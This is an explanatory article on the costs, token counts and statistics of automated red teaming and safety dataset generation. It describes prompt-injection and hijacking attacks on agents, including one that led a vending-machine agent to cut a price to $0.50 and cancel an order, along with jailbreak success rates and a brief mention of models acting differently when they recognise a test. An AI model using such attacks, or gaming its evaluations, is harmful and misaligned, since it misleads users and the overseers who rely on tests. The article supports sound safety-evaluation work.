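# The cost and compute of automated red teaming and safety dataset generation

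## What automated red teaming and dataset generation do

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to learn how it fails before users or attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities and outputs. *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind method for organising such tests, starts from that definition. In automated red teaming, language models do some or all of the work, with one model writing the attacks and another grading the results. Dataset generation uses the same methods and saves the outputs to train a safer model or test the next one.

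An online shop might have an assistant that runs on a language model, with instructions that include a staff discount code and an order never to give it to customers. A red teamer would try to get the code out, perhaps by asking for it outright or claiming to work in the warehouse. The procedure is the same for more serious risks, such as self-harm advice or stolen data.

### Why developers began to automate

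Anthropic, an AI developer, still did red teaming by hand when Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues wrote *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They hired 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and workers on the main hiring platform earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, in 2022 prices. The whole collection took eight months, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the dataset largely reflects their ideas.

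A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had published an automated alternative in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They argued that the expense of human testers limits both the number and the variety of test cases, so they had a language model write the questions. The chatbot under test answered, and a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) marked the offensive answers. In the basic run, the model wrote half a million questions, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive. Adapting the method to a new kind of failure typically took a few minutes of rewording the request to the question-writing model.

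By July 2026, the case for automation rested as much on training as on testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model of the same name. The company values what its human testers find but says they cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. People still do red teaming, however. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing, and a recent public competition drew more than 250,000 attack attempts from over 400 participants, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the results.

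### The loop

The tester first picks a *test behaviour*, one specific kind of failure to aim for. In the shop example, the failure is the assistant revealing the staff code. The *attacker model* writes an input, the *target model* (the model under test) replies, and the *judge model* classifies the reply as a failure or not. Each round of this loop takes three *model calls*, one to each model. A model call is one request to a model and the reply it returns. If the target's reply is a failure, the loop can end. Otherwise, the attacker revises its approach based on the result and tries again, until it reaches its *query budget*, the maximum number of calls to the target that the tester allows for one test behaviour.

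An *attempt* is one complete try at producing the behaviour, and a *transcript* is the full record of it. An attempt can be a single question or a long conversation. Perez and colleagues let their attacker talk to the chatbot for up to 16 turns, eight on each side. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, so single-question tests would have missed part of the problem.

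Variants of the loop differ mostly in what information the attacker receives after a failed attack. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) keeps the target's session open after a failed attack so that the target can critique it. The attacker receives only this critique, which it combines with the history of its earlier attempts. This adds a model call to every failed round, which is worthwhile if it saves enough rounds.

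The judge does not have to be a language model. A simple program could search each reply for the discount code at almost no cost, although it would miss a reply that spells the code backwards. Perez and colleagues used similar pattern matching to catch phone numbers. Rudeness has no fixed string to search for, so the tester needs a classifier, a general language model with written criteria, or a person. One project can use more than one kind of judge. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a language model to grade policy breaches and a mechanical check for refusals when testing whether a system refuses too much. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 51% used classifiers, 46% used language-model judges, 18% searched for refusal phrases and 17% used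 human annotators, often in combination.

Any of these can miss a leak or wrongly flag the assistant for quoting a code that the shop printed in its public newsletter. A judge's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as failures.

### When the target can act

A chat target only returns text, but an agent can also use tools to look up an order, send an email or move money, so the failure to look for is usually an action. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, the tester will want to know whether someone can talk it into paying a refund to a stranger's card. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for tool-using agents, includes a group of scenarios in which a refund must follow an authorised path. Its hand-written core pairs 17 adversarial tasks with 23 benign ones, at least one for every attack. The benign tasks are needed because an agent that refused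 every refund would withstand all the attacks but be useless.

The attacker can also manipulate an agent without talking to it, by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read while working. This is called prompt injection, or agent hijacking in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Some targets are live systems. OpenAI set GPT‑Red on an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT‑Red practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch the agent's tool calls, and then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

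Grading actions takes some care because an agent can botch a task without the attacker gaining anything. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) therefore reworks an existing customer-service benchmark to count violations of company policy but not ordinary incompetence. The judge's criteria in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) flag refunds larger than the customer's payment and account access granted on the basis of a name alone. They treat declining a cancellation that policy forbids as correct.

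Agent tests tend to cost more per attempt because something has to simulate the world in which the agent acts. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, the attacker does this and is called the *auditor*. The researcher writes a short seed instruction in plain language, which the auditor uses to invent a company, play the user, and make up the results that the agent's tools return. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to try another approach. One model writes all of this text and another reads it. Developers charge for their models by the *token*, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so a simulated office full of emails costs much more than a question about a discount code.

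### Fixed lists and adaptive search

In the simplest test, the tester writes a list of prompts once, sends it to every model and counts the failures. Ofcom calls this a benchmark test and considers it useful for ranking models, since they all face the same prompts. No prompt depends on an earlier reply, so the tester can send them all at once and estimate the cost beforehand. In an adaptive search, each new input depends on the model's previous reply, so the steps must run in sequence. The results are also hard to compare across models, because each model receives different prompts.

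This is worth the trouble because a fixed list of attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. In January 2025, CAISI reported tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted hijacking better than most models of its day. The strongest attack in a public test suite succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, then developed new attacks against this model using some of the tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. People adapted the attacks, and the model is long out of date, but the gap came from fitting attacks to the target, which automated search tries to do without people.

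A fixed list of attacks also becomes less useful as models are trained to resist them. An early version of GPT‑Red found a class of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against OpenAI's GPT‑5.1. Those attacks succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol, which followed further rounds of training against automated attackers. A tester who relied on a saved list of them would now get a reassuring result but learn little about new classes of attack.

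### One failure, a rate or a dataset

How much testing is enough depends on what the tester wants to learn. If the tester only wants to know whether the assistant can leak the code, one transcript of a leak is enough, and the loop can stop at the first success. A long run without a leak is much weaker evidence that the assistant can't leak it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming traditionally served this qualitative purpose. Testers increasingly want numbers from it too.

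To estimate how often the assistant leaks, the tester has to decide whose questions count, draw a sample of them, keep testing after the first leak, and record refusals as carefully as failures. The usual summary is the *attack success rate*, the share of test behaviours that the attacker produced at least once within a stated number of attempts. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. In CAISI's tests of five hijacking tasks, single attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and repeating each attack 25 times against the same agent raised the rate to 80%. Many papers use the same term for the share of individual attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing such figures to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Neither measure gives the rate at which ordinary customers would see a leak,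 since few of them try to extract staff codes.

Red teaming takes more attacks when the goal is to produce training data than when it is to compare models. Ganguli and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model size and safety method. They collected between 1,151 and 3,081 attacks on each of eleven combinations, which was enough for their comparisons, and 17,739 on the twelfth because they planned to train on those conversations.

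Training data also needs variety, which a successful attacker may not provide. Perez and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each offensive reply it provokes. In the most aggressive setting, the success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked. These questions are enough to show that a failure exists, but training on them is close to training on one example repeatedly.

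Turning test results into data otherwise takes few steps. Every transcript from the shop contains an attack, a reply and a verdict. The attacks can go into the next fixed list. Pairing a reply that leaks the code with one that politely declines makes a training example for the assistant, and replies with their verdicts can train a cheaper judge. Someone has to filter the output first. Perez and colleagues kept a question only if it was new and contained a question mark, but most projects filter much more strictly. The share of items kept is the *yield*.

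The items then need labels. Ganguli and colleagues showed their crowdworkers two replies at every turn, asked which was more harmful, and used the answers to train a model that scores harmlessness. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a system that trains attacker, defender and judge together, takes the judge's labels from a majority vote among several experts. OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks directly in training GPT‑5.6, and GPT‑5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI measured this in scenarios it had kept out of training, but GPT‑Red had also generated the training attacks, so the figure is weaker evidence of how the model handles attacks from other sources.

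### What a campaign uses up

A *campaign* is one complete round of testing on one version of a model. The number of model calls grows with the number of behaviours, attempts and turns. Each call uses tokens, and processing them takes computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (*FLOP*), single steps of arithmetic, or in trillions of them (*TFLOP*). A tester who rents a model through its developer pays for computation through the price per token, while one who runs the model on her own machines has to find the hardware. Adaptive searches also take time that extra spending cannot entirely remove, because the attacker must wait for each reply before revising the attack.

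Human attention is the hardest of these to measure. Anthropic says that Petri lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort". The pilot tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions, or 1,554 transcripts at one conversation per pair. The judge picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to look at, and Anthropic reports that Petri has been most valuable when someone also read transcripts carefully.

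In July 2024, Ofcom estimated that a hypothetical social media company would need 143 person-days of staff time to test a new chatbot with 10,000 prompts, most of them machine-made variations on hand-written ones. It left out computation, reasoning that most services could use machines they already had. Two years later, OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a general language model into a usable product. The difference partly reflects the two purposes, since Ofcom was estimating the staff time for a single exercise and OpenAI was building an attacker it could reuse.

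## How to count the calls and price them

A tester can estimate most of a campaign's cost before sending a single prompt, because the number of model calls follows from a few choices:

calls = (test behaviours × attempts × turns × calls per turn + judge calls) × repeats × model versions × configurations

A turn is one message from the attacker and one reply from the target, so it takes two calls. Suppose a tester has 200 test behaviours and allows 50 attempts at each, with five turns per attempt. That makes 200 × 50 × 5 × 2 = 100,000 calls. Judging each finished attempt once adds 10,000, for a total of 110,000.

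The multipliers outside the brackets are easy to forget. If the tester runs everything three times to see how much the results vary, on two versions of the model, with and without a safety filter, the count rises 12-fold, to 1.32 million. Factors of this size are common in careful work. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran each combination of target, auditor and judge ten times.

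The 110,000 is a maximum. If the tester drops a behaviour after the first success, a weak model needs fewer calls than a model that resists every attack, which needs the full number. Safer models therefore tend to cost more to test.

Two calls per turn is also close to the minimum for an adaptive conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves for realism before the target sees it, which makes three calls per turn, or more when the auditor has to rewrite. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses many more calls to improve realism, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In the version used for the main comparisons, the auditor drafts four candidate actions at every turn and revises each of them twice,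 following criticism from a copy of the target. Another copy compares the versions after each revision, and a knockout tournament picks the winner of the four. One action therefore takes 31 calls (4 drafts, 8 critiques, 8 revisions and 11 comparisons) instead of the usual one.

The number of judge calls can grow in the same way. Petri's standard judge scores a transcript on all of its dimensions, such as deception or sycophancy, in one call. On 65 transcripts, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a judge scoring one dimension per call agreed better with human labels, but they used it for only two of their measures. Using it for all 38 of Petri's current dimensions would turn the 10,000 judge calls in the example into 380,000, nearly four times as many calls as the attacks themselves require.

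### Why long conversations cost so much

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software normally resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds *s* tokens, the target model reads *s* tokens on the first turn, 2*s* on the second, and *s*·*T*(*T* + 1)/2 in total over *T* turns. At 500 tokens a turn, it reads 7,500 tokens over five turns and 232,500 over 30, so a conversation six times as long requires 31 times as much reading. The formula overcounts slightly because it includes each reply in the target's reading on the turn when the target writes it. The attacker has to read the conversation too, which roughly doubles the total.

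Anything added early in a conversation increases the cost of every later turn. A 2,000-token set of company instructions adds 10,000 input tokens to a five-turn conversation and 60,000 to a 30-turn one.

*AgentPrivArena* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private data, found that an agent working alone used about 37,000 tokens per task. Adding a second model to audit the agent's work roughly doubled the total, though the auditor's own calls made up less than a quarter of the new total. Most of the increase came from the agent working over a longer context, which now included the auditor's notes. A simple privacy instruction cut token use by about a third because the agent explored less. A budget that only added the auditor's tokens to the agent's original total would have missed both changes in the agent's own token use.

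### From tokens to money

Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 as of May 2026 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic has since released newer models, but these prices still illustrate the proportions. The table shows what the example campaign would cost with Opus 4.7 in all three roles, assuming the judge writes a 100-token verdict on each attempt.

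| | 5 turns per attempt | 30 turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 110,000 | 610,000 |
| Tokens the attacker and target read | 150 million | 4.65 billion |
| Tokens the judge reads | 25 million | 150 million |
| Tokens all three write | 26 million | 151 million |
| Price without discounts | $1,525 | $27,775 |

The longer campaign makes 5.5 times as many calls but costs 18 times as much, so one project's price per call is of little use to a project with longer conversations.

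*Prompt caching* removes much of this penalty. The developer stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Opus 4.7, storing text for five minutes costs $6.25 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input, and each later reading costs $0.50, a tenth of the ordinary price. Five-minute caching therefore saves money from the second reading onward. Storing text for an hour costs $10 per million tokens, so it saves money only from the third. In the 30-turn campaign, five-minute caching would cut the cost of the attacker's and target's reading from $23,250 to $4,050 and the whole bill to about $8,600. Writing would then make up 44% of the bill, up from 14%.

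*Automated Benchmark Auditing* reports a similar saving from caching. Its auditor is an agent that reads through benchmark tasks over many turns to check them. The 60 sampled audits cost about $0.60 each on average. In a typical audit, the agent read between 100,000 and 600,000 tokens from the cache, which cost $0.05 to $0.30. At the full input price, the same tokens would have cost $0.50 to $3.00.

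The discount applies only if the beginning of the request stays the same, so OpenAI advises developers to put reusable instructions and tool definitions first. In a judge's prompt, the grading criteria would go before the transcript. An attacker whose opening instructions change at every turn would lose most of the discount.

Developers may also offer a *batch discount*, a lower price for requests that can wait. This works well for a fixed list of prompts or for finished transcripts that need judging, but poorly for adaptive attacks, because each message depends on the previous reply. The tester could send the first attacker call of all 10,000 attempts as one batch, but the target's replies would need a second batch and the attacker's next messages a third. If each batch took a day, a five-turn campaign would last ten days and a 30-turn campaign two months. Batching only the judge's calls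 avoids this delay, but a 50% discount on them would take only $75 off the $1,525 bill.

*Reasoning tokens* raise the cost. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for it as output even when the customer can't see all of it. An example in the older documentation for Anthropic's Petri allowed the auditor 10,000 reasoning tokens per turn and up to 40 turns. Using the full allowance would produce 400,000 reasoning tokens and cost $10 per audit at Opus 4.7's price. The visible text of a 30-turn conversation in the example campaign costs less than $0.40 to write.

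Reasoning by the auditor may not be worth this much. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the post that introduced the tool, describes a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4 in which reasoning made runs two to three times as long without improving the results. Anthropic cautions that this may not hold for other models, and the current advice is to use an auditor model that reasons well and let it reason.

### From tokens to computation

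A tester who runs open models on her own hardware needs to know how much computation the tokens require. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard approximation. One forward pass, in which a model processes text without learning from it, takes about 2 × *N* × *L* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and *L* is the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

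By this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 32 TFLOP to process 2,000 tokens. The five-turn campaign involves about 201 million input and output tokens, which would take 3.2 million TFLOP with models of this size in all three roles. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustained 100 TFLOP per second would finish in about nine hours, or sooner if the software reused its earlier processing of each conversation.

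*N* is the number of parameters active for each token, which can be smaller than the model's advertised size. In one study, Gautam and colleagues used a judge with 122 billion parameters, of which only about 10 billion are active for any one token, so *N* is about 10 billion. The approximation leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long transcripts.

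FLOPs are most useful for comparing attack methods, because the amount of computation behind one "query" can vary widely. One of the attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues studied tests 128 candidate prompts on the model at every step. It also needs a backward pass, which calculates how changes to the prompt would affect the reply and takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. In a query count, that step would equal sending one ready-made prompt. FLOPs also don't depend on which GPU is used. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs don't account for memory limits, waiting time or how much of the work can run in parallel.

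The judge can account for most of this count. In the paper's experiments, the target's replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, while the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200. By the paper's formula, a judge of the same size as the target uses roughly six to twelve times as much compute. Some of the published totals are smaller than a single judge call of that length would need, so the totals may leave out part of the judge's compute.

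GPU-hours are the better unit for planning work on particular machines. Each run of 200 behaviours took Ehghaghi and colleagues between half an hour and ten hours on one GPU, depending mostly on the attack. For a model rented from its developer, money is usually the only practical unit, because developers rarely publish the size of their leading models. Dollar costs go out of date when prices change, so it helps to report token counts as well.

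### Counting a real design

Anthropic published enough detail about its October 2025 Petri pilot to apply the formula. Five models each served as auditor on all 111 seed instructions, so each target went through 111 × 5 = 555 conversations. The same five models judged every transcript, which produced 2,775 sets of scores per target. Across 14 targets, the pilot produced 7,770 transcripts and 38,850 sets of scores.

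The number of situations tested contributes a factor of 111 to these numbers. Using five auditors and five judges contributes another factor of 25, which Anthropic accepted to reduce the influence of any one model's biases. For Petri 2.0, in January 2026, Anthropic expanded the list of seeds to 181 but used only two auditors and three judges, so each target required 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores. The new design covers 63% more situations with 35% fewer conversations.

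Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. With the release of version 3.0, it announced that it had handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. The default run uses more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, which by the formula is a little over 10,000 calls per target. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes this run as "typically a few hours and a non-trivial API spend". Meridian Labs suggests starting with a handful of seeds.

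According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the two main settings for controlling cost are the turn limit and *compaction*, which shrinks the auditor's context when it gets too long. The turn limit matters so much because each turn re-sends the earlier text. At 500 tokens a turn, cutting the limit from 30 turns to 15 reduces the tokens read by almost three quarters, from 232,500 to 60,000. Compaction also limits this growth but loses some detail from the transcript.

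The auditor typically uses the most tokens, because it reads the full history and plans its next move at every turn. The judge runs once per audit, so Meridian Labs recommends using the strongest model available for it and letting it reason at length. But whenever the auditor rolls a conversation back, the judge has to read the abandoned branch as well as the final one.

The number of runs here is also the product of the settings. An example in the documentation runs three targets at two turn limits, which makes six full runs. Repeating each five times would make 30. Spending more won't necessarily make the runs finish sooner, because the developer's limit on requests usually determines how many audits can run at once.

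Gautam and colleagues measured Petri's token use on local models with eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. The average run used 717,000 tokens: 467,000 for the auditor, about 139,000 for the judge and 111,000 for the target. A run appears to mean one pass through all eight scenarios, which would be about 90,000 tokens per scenario. SimpleAudit, a simpler tool by the same researchers, used 422,000 tokens per run.

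These counts would be a misleading guide to price. Of the auditor's 467,000 tokens, 306,000 came from the cache and only 11,000 (2%) were output. At Opus 4.7's prices, the cached tokens would make up about 13% of the auditor's cost and the output tokens 23%.

These token counts are useful for choosing between adding a judge and running more conversations. Per scenario, the auditor and target together used about 72,000 tokens and the judge about 17,000, so having a second judge score an existing transcript would take about a quarter as many tokens as running a second conversation. If the pilot's transcripts were of similar length, its 7,770 conversations and five judges would have used around 1.2 billion tokens, more than half of them for judging. This is a rough guess, because the pilot used larger models and different scenarios.

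### What the calls find

If every attempt runs to its full length, a campaign that collects 10,000 refusals costs about as much as one that collects 10,000 failures by the target model. Broken attempts also cost money. In the Petri pilot, Anthropic found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the auditor, confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts. Meridian Labs advises users to check for failed audits before comparing models and to discard or rerun them, and each rerun adds to the number of calls.

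A more expensive auditor can make the results less useful. When Gautam and colleagues replaced their local auditor and judge with GPT-5, token use rose by a factor of about 1.8. The GPT-5 auditor probed so hard that the safety-trained models all scored low, with almost no difference between them. Such an audit might suit a tester looking for failures, but it would not help a public agency much in choosing between two models.

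Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their method of revising every action for realism with spending the same amount on longer audits, in which an ordinary auditor continued for 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The longer audits found more concerning behaviour, but the revised audits were harder to tell from real use. When asked which of two transcripts was more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the revised audit over a genuine conversation 28% of the time, against 18% for the most realistic branch of the longer audits. For current models, which rarely seem to game their tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues would spend the money on more turns to find as much misbehaviour as possible. They would spend it on realism if a tester suspects that the model is gaming its tests.

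## How many trials a safety claim needs

The number of attempts a tester needs depends on what she wants to claim. The statistical minimum rises quickly as failures become rarer.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the shop's assistant leaks its staff code with probability *p* in any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean attempts, the tester can ask how large *p* could be before such a run would be surprising. The usual threshold for surprise is 5%, so she solves

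(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Fifty clean attempts rule out only rates above about 6%.

The table shows what such claims cost at the undiscounted Opus 4.7 prices of the example campaign.

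| Claim | Clean attempts needed | Cost at 5 turns | Cost at 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | $46 | $830 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | $460 | $8,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | $4,600 | $83,000 |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | $458,000 | $8.3 million |

These numbers assume that the model never fails during the test. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4,700 attempts to claim "below 0.1%". A model whose true failure rate is below the limit may also fail the test. At a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 attempts without a failure.

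Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more trials than ruling it out. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 trials. Measuring that rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million trials, whereas 300,000 trials without a failure would be enough to rule it out. As a rough guide, a tester needs to see about 100 failures to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate.

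All of this assumes the tester draws her attempts at random from a defined mix of inputs. Software engineers call this mix an operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability relative to one. A claim that the leak rate is below 0.1% on ordinary customer questions therefore doesn't cover questions about staff discounts. The paper leaves out agent workflows because their tasks depend on one another through memory or tool use. If the shop's agent writes a mistake into its notes, the next 50 orders may go wrong for the same reason, so they don't count as 50 independent trials.

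### Comparing two models

If one model fails 2% of the time and another 1%, 100 attempts on each would produce about two failures and one, and chance could easily reverse the order. To plan a proper comparison, the tester first decides how often she is willing to be wrong. By convention, she accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the *power* of the test. The number of attempts per model is then

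*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two choices. For 2% and 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 attempts per model. Testing both would cost about $700 with five turns per attempt and $12,800 with 30. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes ten times as many attempts, about 23,500 per model, and telling 2% from 1.5% takes about 10,800.

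Sending both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other one also fails, and about 800 prompts are enough. An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for each model, so this reduction doesn't apply.

### Variants of the same prompt

Testers often reach large numbers by writing a few hundred prompts and having a model reword each one many times. If the assistant refuses a request, it will probably refuse the same request with a comma moved, so the second refusal adds little information. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with the *design effect*:

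design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of variants per prompt, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results are among variants of the same prompt, from 0 (no more similar than results from different prompts) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would provide the same amount of information.

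Suppose that 3,000 clean attempts consist of 100 prompts with 30 variants each. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 9.7, so the run is equivalent to about 310 independent attempts and supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, instead of below 0.1%. Adding more variants would barely help, because 100 prompts with this ρ can't be equivalent to more than 333 independent attempts. The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean run, since all the results are the same, so she has to take it from earlier tests that produced some failures.

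The Petri pilot ran 555 conversations, five per seed instruction, and Petri 2.0 ran 362, two per seed. If ρ, the correlation between conversations from the same seed, were 0.5, the pilot's conversations would be worth 185 independent ones and Petri 2.0's would be worth 241. Petri 2.0 gives more information from fewer conversations whenever ρ is above about 0.22.

Kim and colleagues found that failures can cluster tightly. They tested small models on school maths problems, varying the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A tester who never set that fraction to 2/7 would have missed most of the failures.

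But rewording a request can also greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama‑3.1‑8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. Because ρ could be high or low, a tester has to measure it for her own prompts and target.

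### Trying again

An attacker can send the same request many times. If each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has probability *p* = 0.001 of eliciting a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The last figure matches the rule of three, which says that if *n* attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

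Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open models, without using any attack technique. When Llama‑3.1‑8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had produced at least one harmful reply. For the most resistant model, Olmo‑3‑7B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 18%. The test required more than three million replies per model, and a judge's false positives also accumulate over that many replies.

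The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random changes to letters and capitals with a model trained to write attacks, using both against GPT‑4.1‑mini. The random changes succeeded less often on the first attempt but had overtaken the attack-writing model by the 15th.

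The formula applies only if the attempts differ. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), differences can come only from randomness in the prompt, the target or the target's defences. If a target always gives its most likely reply, sending it the same prompt 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends routinely checking the ratio of distinct replies to attempts, which was typically between 0.97 and 1 in its main tests.

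### Why the average rises slowly

Putting an average failure rate into the formula gives the wrong answer because *p* differs between prompts. Suppose a test has two behaviours, with *p* values of 10% and 0.1%. The average is about 5%, which the formula converts to less than a 1% chance of resisting 100 attempts. With the actual rates, the attacker will almost certainly produce the first behaviour within 100 attempts but has only about a 10% chance of producing the second. On average, about 45% of the behaviours will not have been produced.

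When an attacker targets many behaviours, it elicits the easy ones early, and later attempts go to increasingly difficult ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that randomly varies a prompt until one version works. The attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a *power law*, −log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ, where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. With this fit, the researchers could forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples.

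*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why this happens. For any single behaviour, the chance that the target is still resisting falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over behaviours falls more slowly, as a power law, if enough of them have a very small *p*. In the paper's tests on 159 behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set, leading models had enough of these behaviours. Llama 3 8B did not, and its average did not follow a power law.

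Feng and colleagues developed this into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − *p*)ᴺ over this distribution gives, for large *N*,

share of behaviours not yet produced ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* depends on α and β. A small α means that many behaviours have a *p* near zero, so success rises slowly. (Feng and colleagues describe this the other way round in one passage, but it follows from their formula.) With an α of 0.4, halving the share that remains takes 5.7 times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another factor of 5.7.

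To use the method, the tester makes 100 attempts at each behaviour, estimates α from the number of successes, and extrapolates. Feng and colleagues tried it on the HarmBench behaviours with three attacks, two targets and two judges. Their forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that extrapolates each behaviour's observed rate separately. The simpler method treats a behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, even though, by the rule of three, *p* could be as high as 3%, which would make success within 1,000 attempts almost certain. The better forecast takes 15,900 attempts for each combination of attack, target and judge, compared with 159,000 for a direct test.

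The forecast holds only for the attacker, target, judge and set of behaviours used to fit it. The Beta distribution also assumes that the attack can produce every behaviour, so the formula always predicts eventual success.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that these curves follow a clean power law. Earlier work had reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth at large *N*, a change that *Escaping Alignment* attributes to small test sets. Once an attacker has produced every behaviour in a set of 159 except the one with the smallest *p*, only that behaviour's exponential curve remains. The evidence supports extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, but a forecast for a million would be much less reliable.

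### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to try to predict how bad the worst of many future queries would be. For each query in the sample, they estimated the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. This can be above zero even if the model refused every time in testing.

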